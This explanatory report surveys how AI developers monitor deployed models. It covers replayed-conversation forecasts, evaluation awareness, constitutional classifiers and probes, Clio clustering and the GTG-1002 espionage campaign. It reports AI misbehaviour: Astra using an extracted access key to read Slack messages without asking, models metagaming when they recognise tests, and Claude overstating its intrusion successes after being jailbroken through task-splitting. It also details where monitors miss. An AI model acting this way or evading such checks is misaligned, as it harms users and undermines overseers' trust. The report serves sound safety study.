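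To find where the errors came from, they also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This should reproduce its live failure rates, so any gap must come from the simulation. Such gaps explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live system, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they have since fixed.

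Another finding is a good reason to keep measuring after release. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, so a forecast that is correct for the first fortnight can be wrong two months later. This variation may be partly because OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings along the way.

### When a model recognises a test

A test is less informative if evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, changes how the model behaves. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

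Williams and colleagues measured in three ways whether GPT-5.2 recognised that it was being tested. They showed the model complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They searched its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, for statements that it was being tested for good behaviour. They also looked for any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it, which they call metagaming.

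GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Metagaming appeared in 62% to 76% of the conventional tests designed to elicit scheming or cheating, and in 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones.

This is strong evidence that realistic prompts help, at least for ordinary chat. Conventional tests are often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Real conversations contain fewer of these clues, and the mistakes that remained were mostly understandable, since some users do quiz the model or ask for help with homework. But two of the three measures detect only suspicions that the model writes down, so they would miss a model that changed its behaviour without saying why.

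### Simulating agents

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools have real effects. If an unreleased model replayed a programmer's session with working tools, it could delete files or leak data during the test. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, giving it the original session, a copy of the code from the time of that session, examples of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services.

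They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff used its coding agent, Codex. A judge model received a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. The simulation fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI used the method again before releasing Astra in September 2026, replaying 54,218 internal Codex tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Serious misbehaviour meant actions a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one flagged run, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret access key from a running service and used it to read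 Slack messages without asking.

The comparison favours Astra, but evaluation awareness makes it harder to interpret. Astra's reasoning showed signs of this awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The rate in the original sessions was 0.76%, but those sessions came from a mix of models, so the figure isn't directly comparable. OpenAI gives more weight to the results from the judge model, which mistook Astra's simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time. OpenAI also repeated the count using only tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it suspected a test, though it may have had suspicions that didn't appear in its written reasoning.

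Outside testers had more trouble with artificial scenarios. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. The UK AI Security Institute saw Astra break the limits of simulated security exercises, but Astra often considered that they might be simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how much this affected Astra's actions.

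### What replayed conversations leave out

Replaying old conversations with a new model can reveal behaviour that the old model never showed. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it in a simulation built from the earlier GPT-5's conversations, though this was a retrospective test on a single, fairly common behaviour. The method finds only misbehaviour that past situations can provoke. If a release adds a new tool or attracts people with different needs, earlier users' messages may not trigger the resulting failures.

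OpenAI also does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, which could still mean hundreds of cases a day at ChatGPT's scale. The researchers simulate only one reply at a time. Longer simulations did not noticeably improve the estimates in early trials, but a single reply cannot show how a user and a flattering model influence each other over a long conversation.

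The tests also miss any fault that the graders don't detect. For fabricated facts, the grader checks the chain of thought for signs that the model knew its claim was untrue. If future models write down less of their reasoning, the measured rate could fall even if the behaviour stays the same.

It is doubtful that the method would have stopped the GPT-4o update. Sycophancy is not among the 20 tracked categories, although a grader for it would be easy to add, and the audit for unlisted problems might have detected the change. One of the closest tracked categories is encouraging emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a dedicated test set that the company created for this in October 2025. Yet the simulation predicted that the rate of this behavior would fall slightly with GPT-5.4, but it rose to about two and a half times its previous level. OpenAI learned of the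 increase from measurements made after release.

Outsiders can run a weaker version of the method using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT's models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with newer models, and their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The gap is smaller than one might expect from conversations that old. But Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found errors about 37 times larger for the misbehaviour most relevant to agents, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats.

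An independent researcher could therefore use WildChat to compare chatbots from several companies without their help. But she would still need failure rates from live traffic to check her estimates, and only the developers can measure those.

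## Classifiers that screen outputs as they are generated

An output classifier can stop a harmful answer while the model is still writing it, whereas replayed conversations only help a developer estimate how often a new model will misbehave. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two generations of such a system, which it built to keep people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor.

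Claude is trained to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding ways around that training, called jailbreaks. The classifiers are a second line of defence. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on nearly every question in a field. A novice who wants to make a weapon needs correct answers about many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of limited use.

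### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic starts with a list of rules in plain English, which it calls a constitution. One version forbids help with chemical weapons, such as advice on acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. It also lists what the classifier should allow, including school chemistry, common medicines and what cleaning products contain. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted list essential because without it the classifier blocks too much legitimate chemistry.

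A language model without the usual safety training writes requests that cover the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Other software translates and paraphrases these examples and adds simulated attacks. The researchers mix in harmless material from contractors and fine-tune a language model to tell harmful text from harmless text. If a new threat appears, they can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real misuse. However, invented requests may not resemble what people actually type, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to live traffic could improve the classifiers.

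### Stopping a reply midway

The first system uses two classifiers. One checks the question before the model answers. The other evaluates the answer as the model generates it, estimating after every token the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the service stops the answer. Users can therefore read the answer as it appears, without waiting for a check of the whole text.

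Each training answer has a single label, *y*, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The classifier makes a prediction from every opening stretch of the answer, and training penalises each prediction that disagrees with the label:

loss = λ · L(text) + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*(*y* = 1 | first *k* tokens)), summed over every *k*

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty that grows as a classifier becomes more confident in a wrong prediction. The first term preserves the model's ability to predict ordinary text, and λ sets its weight. During training, the researchers gradually replace the current estimate with the highest estimate so far. This matches the live service, where one high score ends the reply.

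Cutting off an answer helps only if it happens before the dangerous part. Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to attempted attacks, of which the system blocked 96.7%. They cut each answer that the output classifier had blocked at the point where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold. A language model judged 117 of these truncated answers harmful, or about 1.2% of all attempts. The software around the classifier can also fail. In one round of testing, an implementation error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error.

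### How well the first version worked

The two best-known results for the first generation of classifiers come from different systems. In one study, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the jailbreaks they reported got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

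The other system used smaller classifiers, and its rules covered only chemical weapons. An automated test made 5,681 attempted attacks using techniques absent from the training data. The guarded model blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, it refused about 1.74% of live traffic, so the narrow subject probably explains much of why refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

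Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to show why classifiers that miss some harmful outputs can still be worth having. Suppose building a weapon takes 50 steps, and someone with an unprotected model has a 95% chance of completing each one. Because the most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, the researchers assume that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail on 60% of the steps. On the rest, he gets half the detail and has a 50% chance of success. His average chance per step falls to 77%, and his chance of completing all 50 falls from about 8% to about 2 in a million. A real attacker could retry a failed step or look for help elsewhere, so the true benefit is probably much smaller. The calculation also doesn't cover harms that take only one answer.

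### Reading the question and the answer together

Further testing showed a weakness in the first design, whose output classifier processed answers without the questions. "Yes, in equal parts" could be about pancake batter or a poison, depending on the question. The successor uses an exchange classifier, which evaluates each answer alongside its question as the answer is generated.

This roughly halved the rate at which human attackers found serious weaknesses in tests, but it cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair because a larger model had to read the answers. Cunningham and colleagues cut the cost with a two-stage check, in which only suspicious exchanges reach the better classifier. Anthropic had planned a similar check in 2024 for its slower monitoring.

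### Why a second check helps so much

Imagine a million conversations, of which 10 are harmful. A classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It finds 9 of the 10, but it also flags about 1,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. This is the base-rate problem: when harmful cases are very rare, even a tiny rate of false alarms produces far more false flags than true ones. In general, the share of flags that are correct is

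precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *r* is the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* is the share of harmless ones that it flags.

Suppose a more careful classifier then reads the flagged conversations and keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. About 8 true and 10 false flags remain, so nearly half are correct. The operator runs the careful classifier on only about a thousandth of the traffic, but the system misses one more harmful conversation, bringing the total to 2 of the 10.

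The example works only if the second classifier can catch the first one's mistakes. If the same harmless phrases triggered both, the second might keep half the false flags, leaving about 500. A developer should therefore pair checks that make different mistakes, even if the checks in another pair each score slightly better on their own.

A first classifier that passes requests to a second one can also be set to flag many more requests than one that refuses them, because a harmless user whose question goes to the second classifier normally notices nothing. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* compares this to referring a request to a manager.

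Engineers have long used staged checks, including in a well-known 2001 system for detecting faces in photographs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a variant with two thresholds, in which only the cases between them go to the more compute-intensive model. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to that model and uses more compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's version, in which the first stage checks only whether the subject is a dangerous one, such as biology. OpenAI also reviews its agents' work in stages.

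### A first check that costs almost nothing

In Anthropic's first two-stage design, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the better second-stage one and passed on about 10% of the traffic. Together they used about 0.43 (1/3 + 1/10) of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of that total, so any large further reduction had to come from there.

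Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe. As Claude produces each token, its network computes a large set of intermediate numbers called activations, which it would normally discard. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*p*(harmful) = σ(*w* · *a* + *c*)

Here *a* stands for the activations, *w* for the weights and *c* for a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The probe needs little extra computation because Claude has already computed the activations. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model by Google, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small model. During training, the researchers average the scores over 16 tokens so that one alarming word doesn't cause a whole answer to be flagged.

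If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange. The system then adds the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. In tests on stored attacks, a combination of this kind did better than either part alone because the two tended to make different mistakes. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

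There is some doubt about how much such probes add. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) argues that, at the same rate of false alarms, such monitors do no better than the model's own refusals. In one of its examples, a user asks for synonyms for "happy" to "murder" in an essay. Google's Gemma-3-12B refused this harmless request, and a monitor reading its internal state also flagged it, apparently copying the model's mistake. The criticism probably applies less to Anthropic's probe. Cunningham and colleagues never count a refusal as a successful attack, so a probe that only echoed refusals would not have reduced the number of successes. Their probe did nearly as well as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5.

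### Results for the successor

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, meaning it scored real conversations without interfering with them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic on for further screening, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. Human testers separately attacked each design. The researchers counted a weakness as serious if a single method drew answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

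| Design | Serious weaknesses found | Live traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% | 3.5 |

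The cost saving is the most convincing result. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, which makes checking every conversation much easier to justify.

False alarms fell by less than Anthropic suggests. Its summary reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the higher figure comes from the 2025 study of chemical-weapons rules. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report for the previous generation, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, whereas the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The difference may be slight, because if 10 conversations in a million were harmful, as in the example above, at least 490 of the 500 refusals would be false alarms.

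There is encouraging but limited evidence that the final system is harder to defeat. At the earlier design's rate, testers would have found between three and four serious weaknesses in 198,000 queries on average. Even at that rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance, assuming the discoveries were independent. The target questions and the payments to testers also changed between rounds. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in over 1,700 hours, although experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage design that preceded it, using substantial effort and automated tools.

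### Stricter filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic set its filters much more strictly for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Fable has the same underlying hacking abilities as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had decided in April not to release to the general public. When a request triggers a filter, the service passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*.

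Complaints about the filters came quickly. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that standard cancer terminology triggered them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a downgrade after the question "What is protein?", though the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards. These anecdotes don't establish a false-alarm rate, but they suggest that many interventions affected harmless users.

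A rate near 5% would be a hundred times the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured, though the two figures aren't directly comparable. Fable's filters cover hacking and the development of advanced AI as well as biology, and Anthropic counted sessions instead of single queries. A false alarm also matters less to the user if another capable model answers the question. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends Anthropic's decision to prioritise avoiding misses, arguing that without such filters the public would have had only Opus. His argument is reasonable for most users, but less so for a biologist whose ordinary work keeps triggering the filters.

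Anthropic had planned to handle requests about building advanced AI differently, by making Fable's answers worse without telling the user. It dropped the secrecy a day after the release, following a backlash, and agreed to openly switch these users to Opus 4.8. Hidden interventions damage trust, and they also weaken monitoring, because users who don't know that a filter has acted can't report false alarms, an important source of information about the developer's mistakes.

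### Harm that the rules leave out

Anthropic aims each of its real-time classifiers at specific policy violations, and a classifier provides little evidence about anything else. Suppose the cleaning shop's chatbot wrongly tells the customer that two bathroom cleaners are safe to mix. The constitution for chemical weapons permits discussion of the properties of household chemicals. A classifier that followed it perfectly would let the answer through, because it checks for forbidden help, not accuracy. The flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update would have passed for the same reason.

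Other harms build up over time, so a classifier that reads one exchange can miss them. Someone may split misuse across many innocent-looking requests, or a chatbot may gradually affect a vulnerable person. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, argue that nobody can monitor psychological harm directly because it depends so heavily on the user. They define eight observable chatbot behaviours that increase the risk, detect them in single responses and add up the detections over time. They built a set of 47,062 synthetic responses to compare trained classifiers, a language model judge, and a cascade of the two. In a test on conversations about delusions, the warning signs clustered within particular conversations, which makes adding them up more informative. A high count shows that the chatbot behaved in a risky way but does not establish that the user was harmed.

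### Estimating the misses

An operator can count false alarms by reading the flagged conversations. Misses are much harder to count because they are unlabelled and mixed in with all the other unflagged conversations. In the base-rate example, the first classifier missed one harmful conversation among about 999,000 unflagged ones. Reviewers would have to read 95% of those at random to have a 95% chance of finding it.

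Developers can estimate how often a classifier misses harmful content by planting known harmful cases, as Anthropic's testers in effect did, but the estimate covers only the kinds of attack the testers try. Miss rates can differ greatly between kinds. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that Llama Guard, a widely used Meta classifier, caught 97.4% of openly harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreak attempts. A single average catch rate would depend mostly on how many examples of each kind the testers included. Llama Guard also flagged 3% of harmless prompts.

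Another approach is to compare one classifier with another. Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude assess many conversations immediately after replying and flag suspicious ones for later review, without blocking anything. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on Fable 5, this self-assessment found 78% of the conversations that a costlier classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. These percentages leave out any harmful conversations that both systems missed. If the costlier classifier caught 80% of all harmful conversations and all its flags were correct, Claude's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 82%. A false-alarm rate of 1% would mean about 10,000 false flags in a million conversations, so the system is better suited to choosing conversations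 for further checks than to blocking them.

Developers can also search old transcripts for harmful content that was missed at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the human side of those conversations for harmful biology. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests. Staff read the 62 and a random sample of 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The search was possible only because Anthropic still had the transcripts, and it could not reveal anything that Sonnet 5 overlooked.

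Finding no misuse is even weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, all involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. Those models' stricter safeguards may have stopped attackers or driven them to other models. But Fable was available for less than three months of that period, and Anthropic would have reported the same result if its monitors had missed the misuse.

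## The espionage campaign Anthropic found in its own traffic

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service and found that a hacking group was using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. It named the group GTG-1002 and said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Almost everything outsiders know about the case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and a shorter post under the same title.

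The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* reports four.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for detecting hacking and began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after the first signs.

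Monitoring probably cut the campaign short, but it did not prevent the first break-ins. Anthropic gives no start date, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took. Some of the group's work with Claude continued across sessions over several days, which suggests that detection took at least a few days.

Banning the accounts stopped the attackers from using Claude but could not remove them from computers they had already entered. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed access to these computers on to other teams. Those teams could keep using that access without Claude until the victims shut them out, so notifying the victims mattered at least as much as the bans.

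### How much of the work Claude did

Anthropic attributes 80–90% of the "tactical" work to Claude but does not say what unit it used to measure that share. Its shorter post makes the broader claim that AI performed 80–90% of "the campaign". People chose the targets, approved the main steps and decided which stolen data to keep, making perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Claude's share of that example was at least about 86% by time, but would be far lower by important decisions.

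The estimate rests on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. Anthropic originally wrote in the post that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person typing, so software must have sent many of the requests. But the attackers had written software to run the operation, so we can't tell from speed alone which steps Claude decided on and which the attackers had programmed in advance.

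Claude also exaggerated its successes. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, and an investigator reading the transcripts would too, because a break-in Claude reported may not have happened.

### Why single requests looked harmless

The attackers divided their work into small technical tasks and presented it as defensive security testing. Security professionals do similar work with their clients' permission, and a single request rarely shows whether a client has agreed. An output classifier strict enough to block every such task would also block many of these professionals.

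The campaign looked much stranger as a whole, because few security testers examine dozens of unrelated organisations in several countries at the same time. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but doesn't say which monitor caught it.

Account-level analysis looks for this kind of evidence by combining everything an account does over days or weeks. Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that an analyst looks for four warning signs, each 20 times as common in attackers' accounts as in others. If the signs are independent, the odds that an account belongs to an attacker are

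odds after *k* signs = odds before × 20^*k*

The chance is about 1 in 5,000 with one sign, so banning the account would almost certainly be a mistake. It rises to about 62% with all four, which easily justifies a closer look. Real signs overlap (an account that sends requests very fast will usually also send a lot of them), so the true figure for all four would be lower. Weak signs can still add up to a good lead if the monitor tracks the account over time.

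### Grouping conversations without reading them all

Another approach is to sort all traffic by topic and look for unusual groups, without first suspecting any account. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic did this. Clio is the best-documented example of this kind of analysis, but Anthropic has not said whether it helped find GTG-1002.

Claude first writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for. Other software turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into *k* groups, trying to minimise

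Σ ‖*x*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ‖²

where *x*ᵢ is the embedding of conversation *i* and *m*ᵢ is the average embedding of its group. The algorithm thus puts each conversation with the ones it most resembles. Claude gives every group a title and a summary, and Clio arranges the groups from broad to narrow so that an analyst can browse them like folders.

To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio assigned topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. An example run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, analysing 100 million conversations a day would cost about $49,000 a day, which a large developer could afford.

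In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and removed them. Because Clio compares meanings instead of exact words, it also grouped conversations that a simple search for repeated text would have missed.

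Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers. They had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two generally agreed (a correlation of 0.71), but the classifiers wrongly flagged job applications, security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This method can't detect mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share.

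### Privacy protections and the safety exception

When Anthropic uses Clio to study how people use Claude, four measures protect their privacy. Claude leaves private details out of its description of each conversation. Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. Claude leaves out private details again when it summarises a group, and a final automated check removes any group whose summary still contains them. Private details include anything that could identify a person, a small business or a village.

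An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in Clio's final groups. But Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from its output, so one clean audit should not be taken as proof that the output is private.

For safety investigations, Anthropic drops two of the four measures, the minimum group size and the final check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. This is reasonable because a few attackers could easily form a group small enough for the privacy rules to discard. As a result, Clio's strongest privacy claims do not apply when Anthropic is looking for misuse. Staff review suspicious groups before acting, and Clio's output does not trigger automatic bans.

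The safety version of Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is of little use against a single extreme case. It also leaves out some customers, including trusted organisations with zero data retention, whose inputs and outputs Anthropic doesn't store. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove that a kind of misuse isn't happening.

### Attackers who change accounts

By 2026, Anthropic was also using metadata (information about the traffic other than its text) and other signs of irregular activity to link accounts to the organisations behind them. This was necessary because a single operator could use many accounts. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, describes one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. Operators whom Anthropic connects to the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly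 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data for Alibaba's own models. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the operators quickly moved to another set.

Stolen API keys, the credentials that software uses to connect to a model, create the opposite problem, because an attacker and an innocent customer share an account. One political hacker used stolen keys partly to hide his requests among the key owners' ordinary traffic. Account-level analysis may still reveal the change, but banning the account would also cut off the customer.

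Real-time classifiers can supply the first lead in these investigations. In May 2026, one blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform used a service with zero data retention to hide the content of the scientists' work. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator returned within days.

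### How long operations ran

Anthropic argues that it can often disrupt influence operations before they get going, because it may see them while people are still planning campaigns and writing posts. Its 2026 report also includes operations that had been running for weeks or longer. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onward, so the company cannot have acted on the first two cases below before then.

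| Operation | Activity before Anthropic stopped it | Evidence of duration |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news sites traced to a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles | Several sites published almost identical articles on 11 September 2025 |
| Former editor-in-chief of a Russian state outlet | Fabricated claims about Moldova's president | The claims preceded the election of 28 September 2025 |
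| Political hacker using stolen keys | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets | The campaign ran for a month |
| Suspected members of an extortion group | Attacks on several further organisations | They used one stolen key for about three weeks |

Anthropic says it disrupted the French network early, before it could build a real audience. Most of the articles attracted little attention. But the network had been active for at least 11 weeks by then, and in the Moldovan case Anthropic acted at least two months after the vote.

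Break-ins leave much less time to respond. In one case, the extortion group went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so an alert the next morning would have come too late.

### Doubts about the espionage report

Many security researchers doubted Anthropic's account of GTG-1002. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some called it "made up" or overstated. Their most practical complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces an attack leaves behind, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers. Companies can search their own records for these traces to look for the same intruders. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without them, companies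 could not tell whether they too had been victims.

Anthropic shared information privately with authorities, industry partners and some of the affected organisations. That may have reached most of the targets it knew about, but it would not have helped any victim Anthropic had failed to identify. Its 2026 report publishes indicators for many other operations, including web domains and network addresses. This largely answers the complaint for those cases, but the 2025 report still contains no indicators that an outside company could search for.

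Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs that would verify the campaign, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic could hardly publish the full logs, because they would probably contain victims' data and instructions for breaking into computers. But it could have let an independent investigator examine them in confidence and publish conclusions about the main claims.

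The link to China is also difficult to assess, because Anthropic's report states that the Chinese state was involved but doesn't explain how the company reached that conclusion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* describes a critic who gave Claude the report and asked whether it contained any proof of Chinese state involvement. Claude said it contained none, though a chatbot's opinion proves little by itself. Anthropic had not replied to these critics when the article appeared.

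Some researchers thought the story was a marketing tactic to make the technology look more capable than it is, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Anthropic does have an interest in presenting Claude as powerful, and in its report it recommends AI for defending against such attacks. But it also admits that attackers deceived Claude for long enough to break into several organisations, and that Claude invented some of its results, details a company would probably have left out of a made-up advertisement.

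CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* comes closest to a reply. In it, Anthropic and outside experts agree that effective attacks of this kind still need skilled people. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, repeated the main claims to Congress in December 2025. His testimony puts the company's reputation behind the claims but adds no independent evidence. It is reasonable to believe that Anthropic found and stopped a real hacking campaign. The 80–90% figure and the attribution to China deserve more caution because outsiders cannot check them.

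### Estimating the campaigns nobody found

Graham testified that GTG-1002 put considerable resources into avoiding detection, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. Anthropic caught it anyway, which is encouraging. But groups that hid better would not appear in its reports, and Anthropic can see only how people use Claude. It also selects the most notable and novel cases for publication, so the number of published cases doesn't show how common such campaigns are.

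Outside tips offer one way to estimate what Anthropic misses. Biologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For misuse, the two catches would be the campaigns that the developer found and those that outsiders found independently:

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of campaigns that each side found, *m* is the number that both found, and *N* is the estimated total. If a developer found 20 campaigns and outsiders found 10, with 4 in common, the estimated total would be 50, including 24 that neither side found.

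Anthropic does not publish the numbers needed for this calculation. Of the nine influence operations in its 2026 report, it found seven on its own and two after tips, one from OpenAI and one from researchers who track the Russian mercenary company Wagner. It does not say how often outsiders reported an operation it already knew about.

Even with those numbers, the estimate would probably be too low, because a campaign hidden well from the developer is likely to be hidden from outsiders too. The estimate would also work much better for propaganda, which succeeds only if people see it, than for espionage.

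## Flagged ChatGPT conversations and the decision to act

Two sets of lawsuits against OpenAI concern what the company did after its monitoring reportedly flagged a user's conversations. In the first, a 16-year-old discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months before he died. In the second, OpenAI banned a user over violent content without telling the police, and about eight months later she killed eight people.

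### The flags in Adam Raine's conversations

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August. The fullest account of the monitoring is the *First Amended Complaint* by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC. No court has ruled on its allegations.

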